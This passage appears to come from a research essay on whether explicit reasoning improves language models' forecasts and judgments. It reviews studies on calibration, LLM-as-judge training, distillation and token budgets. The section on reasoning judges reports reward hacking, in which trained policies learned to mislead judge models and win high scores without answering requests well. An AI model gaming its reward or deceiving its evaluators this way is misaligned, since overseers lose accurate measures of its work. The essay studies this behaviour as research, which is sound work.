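*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Edison Scientific, includes the control missing from Mantic's experiment. Each model received a biological hypothesis (for example, that a drug makes a gene less active in a line of cancer cells) and up to 16 results from related experiments. It had to give the probability that a direct test supported the hypothesis, without seeing that test's result. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B to state a probability immediately and another to reason first, using the Brier score as the reward for both.

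Reasoning improved Qwen's forecasts before training but not afterwards, when the copy that answered immediately did marginally better. This is evidence against the idea that reasoning helps more after a model has been trained to reason about judgment questions. On this task, the model could learn whatever reasoning had contributed and use it without writing out any reasoning. Reasoning still had one small benefit, which was to make the model less sensitive to the order of the evidence both before and after training.

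Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both at high reasoning effort, were better at ranking the hypotheses than at assigning them accurate probabilities. Their AUCs were 0.752 and 0.737, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than 0.25, largely because their probabilities were systematically too low.

Igoe and colleagues also trained a version of the model that outputs only a number (a classifier) on two fields of biology and tested it on a third. It remained calibrated but lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses. If this holds more widely, a model trained on forecasts might express sensible confidence about philosophical arguments without getting better at telling which are good. Even the calibration may transfer less well elsewhere, because exactly half the hypotheses in every field had support.

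Reasoning did help in *Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning* (2025), which trained models to continue series of numbers, such as wind measurements. On three datasets, a model trained to reason forecast better than one trained to forecast without reasoning. Its forecasts got worse when its reasoning was replaced with text about another series or the main conclusions were reversed, so the model was using what it wrote. Reasoning may have remained useful because finding a trend or a seasonal pattern in a list of numbers takes several steps of computation.

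Reasoning that looks better after training is weaker evidence that reasoning improves judgment. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026), an automated evaluator found an explicit forecasting model in 25% of responses before training and 96% afterwards. To find out whether writing out such a model improved the forecasts, the researchers would need to train another copy of the language model to answer without doing so.

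### Reasoning judges as teachers

Verdicts can also be used to train other models, and how much the judge reasons seems to matter. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated gpt-oss-120b's ratings at high reasoning effort as correct. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, from 0 to 9, for answers to general requests. Some judges gave a score immediately. Others learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and were then rewarded for matching its scores. The researchers then used each judge's scores as the reward for training small language models, known as policies, to answer requests.

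Policies trained with the judges that did not reason soon got nearly perfect scores from those judges, but their ratings from gpt-oss rose and then fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Larger judges only delayed it. With judges that reasoned, the policies' ratings from gpt-oss kept rising.

The judges' test scores did not predict this result. A judge with 14 billion parameters and no reasoning agreed with gpt-oss more closely than a reasoning judge with 4 billion did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet gpt-oss rated the policies trained with the smaller judge much higher. During training, a policy produces answers unlike those in the test set, and it learns to produce more of whatever the judge overrates.

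Liu and colleagues also varied the effort at which gpt-oss produced the reasoning that the judges imitated:

| Effort | Judge's mean tokens | Agreement with gpt-oss | Policies trained by the judge, as rated by gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking than at medium effort |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 | Better than at low effort, especially the one based on Qwen2.5 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 | Best on average |

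The gold standard was itself a model, so this result is weaker evidence for deliberation than it appears. Liu and colleagues read the answers of a policy with very high ratings and found that it had learned to mislead judge models instead of answering requests well. The same policy won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

The ratings may therefore have risen with effort because longer reasoning made the judges better at recognising good answers, or because it made them so similar to gpt-oss that the same things misled both. The second explanation has some support, because when Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without showing them gpt-oss's reasoning, the policies hacked the reward much as they did with judges that didn't reason. Human ratings of the policies trained at each effort level would help to decide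 between the two explanations.

### Two rounds of distillation

The loop from Go instead trains a model to immediately give the verdicts it previously reached through reasoning. Whether this helps depends on how reasoning changes the verdicts.

Suppose a model judges whether objections are sound. It is right 70% of the time and 70% confident, so its Brier score is 0.21. In the favourable case, deliberation corrects 40% of its wrong verdicts and spoils 10% of its right ones. Out of 100 verdicts, 12 become right and 7 become wrong, which raises accuracy to 75%. If distillation works perfectly, the new model is 75% accurate without deliberating. A second round with the same rates raises accuracy to 77.5%. The gain halves with each round, so accuracy approaches 80%.

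In the unfavourable case, deliberation never changes a verdict and only makes the model more confident in its first answer. If each round squares the odds, 7 to 3 (70%) becomes 49 to 9 (84.5%) after one round and 2,401 to 81 (96.7%) after two. The table assumes that confidence matches accuracy when deliberation corrects errors.

| What deliberation does | Measure | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
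|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects errors | Accuracy | 70% | 75% | 77.5% |
| Corrects errors | Confidence | 70% | 75% | 77.5% |
| Corrects errors | Brier score | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Only sharpens | Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Only sharpens | Confidence | 70% | 84.5% | 96.7% |
| Only sharpens | Brier score | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

After two rounds of sharpening, the model does worse than it would by always answering 50%. A developer without the correct answers would see confidence rise in both cases, and faster in the harmful one.

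Even in the favourable case, accuracy can fall in the second round, because most of the remaining errors are ones that deliberation failed to correct. If deliberation now corrects only 10% of them and still makes 10% of the right verdicts wrong, accuracy falls from 75% back to 70%. A developer would therefore need to compare slow and fast verdicts against expert ratings before every round.

In the 2024 paper *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, researchers at Meta tried this kind of distillation and used agreement among a model's own samples to choose which answers to train on. This kind of filter removes unstable verdicts but keeps any mistake the model makes consistently.

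### Training that reduces the benefit of thinking

Training can also weaken the deliberation that is meant to improve on a model's immediate verdict. In AlphaGo Zero, training changed the network but not the search procedure. In a language model, the same weights produce both the immediate verdict and the deliberation, so training one can damage the other.

*Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) reports such damage in small models trained on mathematics with a limit on response length. A response that reached the limit without an answer earned no reward. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B on competition problems before and after training with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

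| Tokens allowed in the test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

Testing the models only at 8,000 tokens would show a large improvement. Much of it probably came from learning to finish in time, since the untrained model ran out of tokens on 95% of the problems. But the trained model had also stopped benefiting from a higher token limit. Even with 64,000 tokens available, models trained this way averaged about 6,200. Zavidnyi and colleagues took a copy trained with a 4,000-token limit and made it continue by adding "Wait" up to four times, but this did not raise its accuracy on these problems.

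The damage also occurred without reinforcement learning. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained the model to imitate its own correct solutions of up to about 4,000 tokens. With 64,000 tokens, the model scored 83.0% when these solutions had ended naturally, but 40.4% when they were longer chains that the researchers had cut off and forced to an answer.

This result suggests a risk in distilling deliberated verdicts by removing the reasoning and keeping the answer, because the next round works only if the new model still gains from deliberating. The evidence is indirect because the models were small and most of the tests were in mathematics. On difficult science questions, the copy trained with the 8,000-token limit was only 2.2 points behind the untrained model at 64,000 tokens. A token limit may also matter little when responses rarely reach it. Liu and colleagues allowed their reasoning judges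 4,096 tokens in training, but even the high-effort judge used fewer than 1,000 on average.
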